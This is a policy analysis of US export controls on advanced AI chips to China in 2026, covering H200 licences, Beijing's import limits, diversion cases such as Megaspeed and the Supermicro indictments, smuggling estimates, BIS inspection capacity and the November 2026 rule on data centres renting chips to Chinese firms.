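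The tariff is easy to enforce because customs officers can see the chips arrive. But it does nothing for security and gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on them would have been about $600 million.

### The licences

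On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released confidential records containing details of the licences. BIS had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips across 21 applications by 11 May, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the number requested as 3,444,160, so BIS approved about a quarter. On 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before the rule took effect, Nvidia had applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. By May, BIS had approved 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

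Nvidia and AMD would together need to sell at least 1.76 million of these two products in the US to ship all the approved chips within the volume limit. Neither company publishes its sales by chip, so outsiders cannot tell how close they came to that total.

The approvals also included 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together with Tencent's, these make up 31% of the total, and the Pentagon lists all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The approvals don't necessarily breach the ban on military users, because a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting BIS's own definition of a military end user. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Still, BIS has not explained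 publicly how it reconciled its approvals with the Pentagon's concerns about these companies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) also objects that Nvidia's applications named "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries. "Possible" is an important qualifier because the committee was relying on public reports about the companies.

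How strict case-by-case review is depends on the people who carry it out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two unnamed people said he had sometimes told them to approve sales over the objections of other departments. If they are right, the certifications may have mattered less than the wish to complete the sales. After the records came out, a BIS spokesperson defended the process, pointing to the extra security requirements in the January rule. Three quarters of the requested chips were also refused or delayed, which suggests that BIS did not approve every request.

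### The deliveries, and Beijing's limits

Very few H200 chips reached China in the first half of 2026. In February, a US enforcement official told Congress that none had arrived, according to Reuters' *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026). In July, Kessler testified that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent had each just received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

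By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology. It approved imports case by case and made companies keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. In practice this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

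*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. It also reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on China's unofficial market in October, about three times its price a year earlier. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, because $2.4 billion would buy only 64,000 chips at the earlier price of about $37,500 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked the sale of most of the stockpile, or one of the figures is wrong.

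The stockpile is also a security problem. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so these chips have already left the United States under licence, but they are not in the data centres whose security the applicants described. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes. With prices triple those of a year before, the stockpile's holders have a strong incentive to sell some of it to a buyer BIS never approved.

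### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions alone could explain the halt, but the announcement also came days after Jensen Huang resigned, while Congress was scrutinizing Nvidia's business in China. Also on 17 November, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls.

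The US government has not withdrawn the January policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the older chips needed no further restrictions because BIS had just limited Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. BIS said it still based its H200 decisions on the January rule. A company with a valid licence could therefore resume shipments if Beijing let the chips in.

In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress review advanced chip sales much as it reviews arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) also reports that the bill would ban sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

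### The case for selling

The simplest argument for the sales is that they bring Nvidia money it can spend on developing its next chips. The company earned $2.4 billion from the sales in one quarter, even though Beijing held back most imports. Huang has argued for years against giving up the Chinese market, and in April he called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

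Supporters also expect the sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A team that writes its programs for Nvidia's chips has to redo part of that work to move to Huawei's, and the amount to redo grows each year it stays with Nvidia. If Alibaba and Tencent buy fewer chips from Huawei, Huawei also has less revenue and fewer demanding customers to help it improve.

Beijing's behaviour suggests that this argument has some merit. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. It would have little reason to reject the H200 unless it thought American sales hurt Huawei.

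But the same behaviour makes the plan hard to carry out, because Washington can't make China dependent on chips that China refuses to import. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for running them. Chinese developers would then get American chips for the work their own chips do worst, while Huawei kept the rest of the market. This would probably be worse for the United States than either free trade or a complete ban.

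### The case against

Critics reply that computing power is what China lacks most. Two days after Trump's announcement, a report said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia chips to train its models. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited the report in a letter to the commerce secretary as evidence that the existing controls were working. The committee argued that total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip, will decide the race. On this view, the H200's age matters little, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

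By total processing performance (TPP), the 879,868 approved chips would equal at least 387,000 B200s, more chips than the United States has agreed to authorise for Qatar through 2028. They would have about 18 times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all uncertified buyers in a middle-tier country combined over three years. But older chips use more electricity for the same work and are harder to combine into a very large cluster, so the real advantage would be smaller than the TPP suggests.

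Deliveries were much smaller than approvals, but several Chinese companies now have 10,000 H200s each. Based on the earlier estimate for the H100, that many chips could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. No published procedure lets BIS find out what these companies are training.

At a House hearing the day before the rule allowing H200 sales took effect, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down the fear that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned about giving it more access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

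The revenue argument for selling the H200 is also weaker than its supporters suggest, because Nvidia can earn a great deal in China without that chip if it can fill its orders for a less powerful product. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, almost fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in its October quarter. But the critics' point about total computing power applies to these cards too, and Nvidia can sell them without the customer lists, lab tests and volume limits that BIS attached to the H200.

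## Diversion through Southeast Asia: Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

A Chinese company that can't get a licence, or doesn't want to supply the customer lists and certifications it requires, can try to buy chips through a company in another country. Southeast Asia suited this well because, until the new licence requirement of November 2026, an exporter could in practice ship advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia without asking BIS, as long as neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The main safeguard was the seller's check on who the customer was and where the chips would go.

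Several criminal investigations show how that safeguard worked. Few have reached a verdict, so most of the evidence is what prosecutors and police allege.

### Who controlled Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company registered in Singapore, became a very large buyer of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it diverted some of them to China. By 8 December 2026, US prosecutors had charged people they say acted on its behalf but had not announced charges against the company.

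Megaspeed's ownership has been unclear for years. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, identified a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, as the man behind it, but could not establish where he was. They went to the address of Monster Investment, another company he owns, and found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company.

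Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, ran Megaspeed. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes her as the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers at the time of the investigation. Reuters has since reported that she was identified as the controlling shareholder, according to *On the day Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia as CEO* (2026), while Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The Singapore police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role.

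A seller that looked up Megaspeed would have found a Singaporean company, which needed no licence. Even if the seller had known about Alice Huang, the ultimate-parent rule might not have required a licence, because it depends on where companies are headquartered, and Huang is an individual.

### How much Megaspeed bought

Public figures for Megaspeed's purchases differ by a factor of six. The New York Times put them at nearly $2 billion in 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting of more than $4.8 billion over two years. Johnson mentions reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The figures may not be comparable, since a deal can include orders that Nvidia never delivered.

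At the 2025 price of about $37,500 per H200, $2 billion would buy about 53,000 chips, $4.8 billion about 128,000 and $12 billion 320,000. The true numbers are probably lower because newer chips cost more. Still, even 53,000 is more chips than Humain is allowed to buy under its November 2025 authorisation, though Humain's chips are more powerful.

The dates are also puzzling. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so if the two years in Evertiq's figure ended in November 2026, Megaspeed could have bought directly from Nvidia for only about the first seven months. Perhaps it bought very quickly, or kept buying from server makers and resellers after that. The original reporting may also have meant an earlier period. Evertiq notes that the US government has not said how much Megaspeed bought before June 2025.

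### What officials and Nvidia checked

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.

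Singapore's police and customs officers had started their own investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. They did not know that the Americans were interested in Megaspeed until BIS inspected it on 24 June 2025, so for about four months the two governments investigated the company without sharing information.

The US departments call the June visit an on-site end-use check and an "enforcement action". Singapore's ministry calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification, in which officials check whether a buyer still has the goods it received. Neither government has published what the officers counted or whether anything was missing. Officers visiting Megaspeed in Singapore would have learned little about the servers that most interested the Singapore police, because companies under investigation had sent those servers through Singapore to Malaysia.

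In October 2025, Nvidia told reporters that its own staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and that it had found no reason to believe the company had diverted chips. The US departments disclosed a year later that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed before making that statement. Nvidia may have stopped as a precaution, which would be consistent with what it told reporters. But anyone who relied on the statement would have had a more favourable view of Megaspeed than the one Nvidia was acting on.

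BIS added Megaspeed and six related entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to Kanchwala, in *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. US exports to the company now need a licence, which BIS will probably refuse, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). In the 17 months between the inspection and the listing, a supplier unaware of Nvidia's decision could have checked the Entity List, found nothing, and sold to Megaspeed in good faith. Investigators sometimes have a good reason to wait, since a listing warns the target, but Megaspeed already knew about this investigation because BIS had interviewed its chief executive.

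### The state of the investigations

The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation in the United States. In Singapore, the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence connected with the suspected false declarations. They returned her passport in February 2026, gave her a stern warning about the inaccurate information and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The ministry says it never investigated her for espionage. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

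Malaysia has the most useful evidence because it can find out what happened to servers after they arrived there. Malaysian authorities are looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary imported AI hardware and then sent it to other countries, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls and has cooperated with inspections. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance. The census could be good evidence if the firm publishes the chips' serial numbers and locations, so that Nvidia can compare them with its sales records. A letter from the firm vouching for Megaspeed would be much weaker evidence, because Megaspeed is paying for it.

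### The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. Evertiq reports that the board had opened an investigation days earlier, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and that the press had linked him personally to a senior Megaspeed executive. Neither the US nor the Singaporean government has confirmed that such an effort existed.

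The connection matters for export controls if it affected Nvidia's decisions to sell to Megaspeed, and there is no public finding that it did. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 22 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reports that input from the US government had left the board confident he posed no national security risk, but that is a judgement about Huang, not past sales. AsiaOne also says the board acted under pressure from President Trump, which makes the reinstatement weaker evidence either way.

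Even if Huang did nothing wrong, the episode exposes a weakness in seller checks. The employees who know a large customer best usually gain the most from selling to it. A compliance officer who doubts that customer must be able to stop the sale even if senior colleagues, including the chief executive, object. Nvidia set up its board committee on export controls only on 17 November, long after it had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

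### Replica servers: the Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, helped found Supermicro, the US manufacturer that supplied the servers. Supermicro is not a defendant. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an FBI official described hundreds of servers going to Chinese customers.

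Prosecutors connected the case to Megaspeed on 8 December, when they unsealed a new indictment. It charges Shuwei "Sam" Shao with conspiring with Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang (a Taiwanese citizen) and others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the group diverted the servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

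From the two announcements and the press coverage, the alleged scheme worked roughly like this:

1. Shao ordered servers through companies he owned, which hid the fact that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China.
2. The conspirators used false documents and a pass-through company, so that the paperwork named an acceptable buyer.
3. They moved the servers through intermediate countries and on to China.
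4. They kept non-working replicas behind for inspectors to look at.

*CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) puts the servers' value at about $2.5 billion. At 2025 prices, that would buy more than 8,000 ordinary eight-chip servers (about 67,000 chips), far more than the "hundreds of servers" in the FBI's March statement. The FBI official may have meant only part of the scheme, or some of the orders may have been for much larger and more expensive systems.

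Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, and The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's own companies develops components for missile and radar systems. If the prosecutors prove this, the scheme got around controls that Washington wanted for military as well as commercial reasons.

Know-your-customer checks depend on the seller wanting to know the truth. If a Supermicro co-founder was helping to conceal the customers, as prosecutors allege, an honest compliance officer there would have struggled to identify them. Vetting the buyer more thoroughly does little to prevent this. Nvidia could have helped by contacting the supposed end user directly, without going through Supermicro's sales staff, although Shao's companies might have been ready for the call.

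The replicas also complicate the argument, popular among supporters of the Gulf deals, that an inspector can just count the racks. An inspector who counts cabinets, or even reads the serial numbers on their labels, could approve a room full of empty boxes. The inspector has to switch servers on and read the serial number stored in each chip, or have them run a calculation that a fake could not finish in time. A company with $4.8 billion of H200s would have about 16,000 servers, and checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. A random sample of 300, as with the racks in Abu Dhabi, would take 50 hours and would work as long as the operator did not know in advance which servers the inspector would choose.

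### False end users: the Singapore server case

Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip-off. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, said it did not come from any government (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Police raided several sites on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day. By November 2026 Singapore had charged five people and six companies.

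The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that three officers of a group of companies called Aperia made false statements to Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Police say the officers claimed that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were ordering.

Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them to other businesses. He also allegedly said he was an employee, but police say he controlled the company.

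Two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). In November 2026, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, an officer of both companies, with one offence for each transaction. If all 917 were eight-chip servers, they held about 7,300 chips and were worth perhaps $275 million.

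Shanmugam said in 2025 that the servers in the case had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but that he did not know whether they stayed there. He said Singapore has "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for help. The later charges do not establish that any server reached China. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors only have to prove that the defendants lied to suppliers. A conviction would therefore be strong evidence that the suppliers' checks failed, but only weak evidence about where the chips are now.

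In its statement on Megaspeed, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that Supermicro had given limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little. US prosecutors may have been reluctant to share evidence about Supermicro while they were preparing their own case against Liaw. But the two countries needed each other's information, since Singapore had the export records and the Americans had access to the manufacturer.

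The sums involved give some idea of how tempting smuggling can be. Police say that one defendant, Alan Wei, bought a house for about S$55 million, using about S$38 million from crime. Together with S$3.2 million in his bank accounts, that S$38 million comes to about US$32 million, or US$35,000 for each of the 917 servers. The profit per server was probably smaller, because Aperia may have sold other servers too. Each fraud charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, but that deters people only if they expect to be caught, and in this case it took an informant to catch the defendants.

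### New labels: Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted a smuggling scheme that started inside the United States. It is one of the few chip cases with a guilty plea. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors said that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

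Prosecutors also alleged that straw buyers told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Thailand and Taiwan. The chips went to American warehouses, where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts.

A domestic sale needs no export licence, so the seller has less reason to ask questions. A customs officer who later opens the box sees a brand that is not on any watch list. Preventing this kind of smuggling requires checks on unusual purchases by small American companies, and enough physical searches of outgoing freight to make relabelling risky. Approving foreign data centres more carefully would not have stopped it.

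The cases failed at different points:

| Case | How the scheme got past checks | What exposed it | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Not established; it bought as a Singaporean cloud company | Commerce Department monitoring in 2024 | Under investigation and on the Entity List |
| Supermicro servers | Front companies and false papers; replicas for inspectors | FBI investigation | Liaw, Chang and Shao charged; Liaw awaiting trial |
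| Singapore servers | Buyers claimed to be the end users | Anonymous tip-off | Five people and six companies charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Straw buyers, new labels and false export papers | US investigation | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty |

No seller's routine customer check is known to have exposed any of these schemes. This is partly to be expected, because a suspicious seller can refuse an order, and refused orders rarely end up in court. The cases therefore show that determined buyers can get past the checks, but not how many others the checks turned away.

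### Warning signs

A seller that looked could have found some of the facts in these cases. Visiting the registered address of a buyer's parent or sister company costs very little, and two newspaper reporters did so in Tan's case. A buyer with a short history and an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars should have to show where the money comes from. If the person negotiating the deal plays down their position in the company, as police say Li did, the seller should ask who makes the decisions.

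Electricity is probably the best test of whether a buyer can use what it orders. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 16,000 servers need roughly 160 megawatts before cooling. A company that claims to run them should have a power contract and a data centre of about that capacity. The company can forge the contract, but the seller can call the utility to check. After delivery, the monthly bills would also show whether the servers were running, because replicas use no power.

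Resale is another sign, though sellers usually learn of it too late. Aperia allegedly resold its servers in 41 transactions, so a supplier that asked to inspect a sample a few months after the first delivery would have had many chances to notice that some were gone. Banks may see signs that suppliers can't. Li is also charged with helping someone get unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and police have brought money-laundering charges against four of the five individuals.

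A seller can learn very little from a billing address about where chips go. According to AsiaOne, a Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, and that the rest of what it billed to companies there went elsewhere. Critics are therefore wrong to treat Nvidia's large Singapore billings as a measure of smuggling. But the minister's figure could also miss some relevant goods. If Nvidia sells chips to Dell in one country and Dell sends the finished servers to Singapore, Nvidia's own deliveries to Singapore might not include them.

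Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Start-ups use co-working spaces, and cloud companies sometimes grow from nothing to billions of dollars in a year or two. A seller that rejected every customer showing one of these signs would lose many honest ones. Several signs together, such as a new company with an absent owner, a huge order and no power contract, should be enough to hold a shipment until someone visits the site.

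### How many chips reach China illegally

The best-known estimate, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips directly. Researchers rely on sources such as press investigations, traders' claims and online advertisements, and one trader's boast can appear in several of them.

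Even the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is large compared with legal trade at the time. The strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy for most of 2024 was the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's. If the smuggled chips were all as fast as the H100, 140,000 of them had the processing power of about 940,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Nvidia to deliver around a million H20s to China that year. Smuggling could have roughly doubled the computing power China gained from Nvidia's data-centre chips in 2024, or added less than a tenth if the lowest estimate is right. This comparison somewhat overstates the smuggled chips' contribution, because the H20 has fast memory and runs trained models better than its TPP suggests.

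By May 2026, BIS had approved about six times as many chips for China as the median estimate of the number smuggled there in 2024. Licensed sales can't have undercut smugglers much so far, because Beijing's import limits have kept H200s scarce and expensive in China. High prices make smuggling more profitable whether Washington or Beijing causes the shortage.

The court cases provide a rough check on the older estimate. At 2025 prices, the Supermicro scheme would involve about 67,000 chips, the 917 Singapore servers about 7,300 and Operation Gatekeeper about 4,300. The total of about 78,000 covers several years, may count some servers twice, and includes allegations that courts haven't tested, chips that authorities seized and chips that may never have reached China. But if even half of that total is right, the lowest estimate for 2024 looks too low, unless very little smuggling happened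 outside these three cases.

### Why the cases cannot give a diversion rate

The 78,000 chips include only the diversion that investigators found. Dividing that number by total sales to the region therefore gives a rate of detected diversion, which may be well below the true rate. If investigators found half of all diverted chips, the true number is about 156,000. If they found a tenth, it is 780,000. The indictments give no basis for estimating the share they found.

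Detected cases are also an unrepresentative sample of smuggling. A scheme worth $2.5 billion leaves a long trail of payments and employs many people who might talk, while someone who moves 50 chips a month in suitcases may never attract attention. Prosecutions could rise in a given year because there was more smuggling or just because there were more investigators. The US departments say that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor investigations, and that Commerce penalties in export cases of all kinds have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. These figures suggest that enforcement has become tougher, but one large settlement can make up most of the penalty total, and neither figure measures the share of smugglers who avoid being caught.

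To measure the diversion rate, BIS would have to look for a random sample of chips. It could take 1,000 serial numbers from the sales records for Southeast Asia and send people to find each chip. If 30 were missing, the rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. The survey would cost much less than a large prosecution. BIS normally inspects the buyers it finds suspicious, which is sensible for catching smugglers but gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

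### How many inspections BIS can do

BIS posts export control officers at US embassies and consulates. They visit foreign companies before a sale to check whether the buyer is genuine, and afterwards to check whether it still has the goods. The Center for a New American Security noted that one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region with hundreds of data centres. BIS can also send agents from the United States for important cases.

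BIS has typically completed about 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, covering everything it controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Its budget, which also funds licensing and rule-writing, was $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and about $235 million in 2026. The 2026 budget is less than a tenth of the alleged value of the Supermicro servers.

More officers would help, but the Megaspeed case shows the limits of adding visits. BIS inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, but neither government has said publicly whether the chips were there. Officers also need technical help to tell a working server from a replica. Location checks built into the chips might eventually reduce how much officers need to travel.

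BIS could make better use of its officers by requiring companies to do some of the checking. Nvidia and the server makers know which chips they sold and to whom. If buyers had to return a signed message from each chip every few months, officers could concentrate on the chips whose messages were missing. BIS could make this a condition of licences under the new requirement for the five countries.

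### Do vetted data centres leak less than resellers?

Validated end users probably pose less risk of diversion than resellers, because validated status ties the chips to approved sites, while a reseller's business is to pass hardware on. After two or three sales, the original seller may not know who owns it. In the Singapore case, the servers allegedly passed through companies that bought and resold them, which the validated end user scheme would have forbidden.

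The public evidence can't settle the question, though. No data centre is known to have validated status, so there is no group of vetted companies whose missing chips we could compare with everyone else's. G42 and Humain have faced more scrutiny than an ordinary buyer, but they have had their chips for only a short time, and nobody has published an independent count of them.

Data centres and resellers can also be hard to tell apart. Li allegedly told Supermicro that his company would hold its servers and lease out their use, as a cloud provider does. Megaspeed presents itself as a cloud company too. A buyer that intends to divert chips has good reason to call itself a data centre, so the label is weak evidence until someone has inspected the building and seen the servers running.

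If BIS certifies some data centres, it should interpret the results carefully, because companies that volunteer for inspections are likely to have the least to hide and might have lost few chips even without the scheme. A fairer test would be to inspect certified and uncertified buyers of similar size at random, using the same method for both.

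## Chinese developers renting chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese developer needs only a contract and an internet connection to rent chips in Malaysia, whereas a smuggler needs false papers, warehouses and a buyer willing to take the risk. Until November 2026, most lawyers would have called such rentals legal.

### How renting abroad works

A company outside China buys the chips and installs them in a data centre. The Chinese developer rents some of them, copies its training data to the data centre, starts the training run from its own office and downloads the finished weights. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the weights of a trillion-parameter model in a little over two hours.

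The training data can be much larger. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, first through a subsidiary in Singapore and later through a new Malaysian company with local directors.

In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, with about 2,300 chips in total. INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was to use them. Because the buyer was Indonesian and INF Tech never took possession of the chips, nobody needed a licence under the usual reading of the rules at the time.

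Nobody knows exactly how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States and the rest from other countries (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The group attributes most of the US share to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026.

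If both figures refer to the same period, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of at least 460,000 Blackwell chips worldwide. That would be more computing power than all the H200 and MI325X chips BIS had approved for China by May. But the estimate for ByteDance ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so the worldwide total could be below 100,000 or above a million.

### The law before November 2026

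Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company, even outside China. Alibaba could not buy H100s for a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur unless the exporter had a licence. But a Malaysian cloud company could buy them and rent them to Alibaba, because BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export.

The AI Diffusion Rule made this less clear by moving the ownership requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the EAR, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether the ownership requirement still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes the guidance that followed as a direct response to this confusion.

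The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May. It said it was still enforcing the ownership requirement for every destination outside the United States. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not affect it.

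BIS also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips. Some Chinese-owned data centres had probably bought chips during the year of confusion, and BIS avoided ordering them to shut down. It did not declare those purchases lawful, and it referred companies to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, in which a company reports its own possible violation in the hope of a lighter penalty.

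### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

The May guidance does not mention renting, but BIS wrote that exporters need a licence when chips are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. The background section of the November rule describes the existing requirement the same way. The dispute over past rentals probably depends on what "for" means.

BIS could argue that if an Indonesian company orders 32 racks because a Shanghai company has agreed to use all of them, the racks are "for" the Shanghai company in any ordinary sense. The old opinions would not settle the matter, because they dealt with whether the cloud service is an export, while this argument concerns a shipment of servers from Taiwan to Jakarta, which plainly falls under the EAR.

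A data centre would reply that the Indonesian company was the chips' end user because it received, owned and ran them. It could cite Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, which concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from offering remote access to places that could not receive the chips. It could also argue that BIS would not have needed a new rule in November if the old one already covered these deals.

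The data centre has the better case under an ordinary cloud contract, when the operator had bought its chips for many customers before a Chinese one signed up. BIS's argument is stronger when the tenant arranged the purchase and rented all the chips. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable" and warns companies to consider their enforcement risk.

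Some rentals were already risky for providers. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS had not broadly regulated remote access but issued a public warning in 2025. The warning concerned training models for Chinese companies when the provider knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that knew nothing about its customer's plans therefore faced little risk from it.

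The House has passed a bill, H.R. 2683, that would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could license remote access itself and punish violations (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, wrote in June 2026 that BIS had no authority to require a licence for such access. If that is right, BIS can regulate the chips but not the cloud service, which helps explain the unusual design of the November rule.

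### When a licence is now necessary

The new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a company to get a licence before it exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The licence requirement applies to the chips, so BIS does not have to claim that renting them out is an export.

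The restriction applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Johnson describes it as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "wherever located". A data centre operator in Norway or Japan therefore needs to consider its Chinese customers just as one in Malaysia does.

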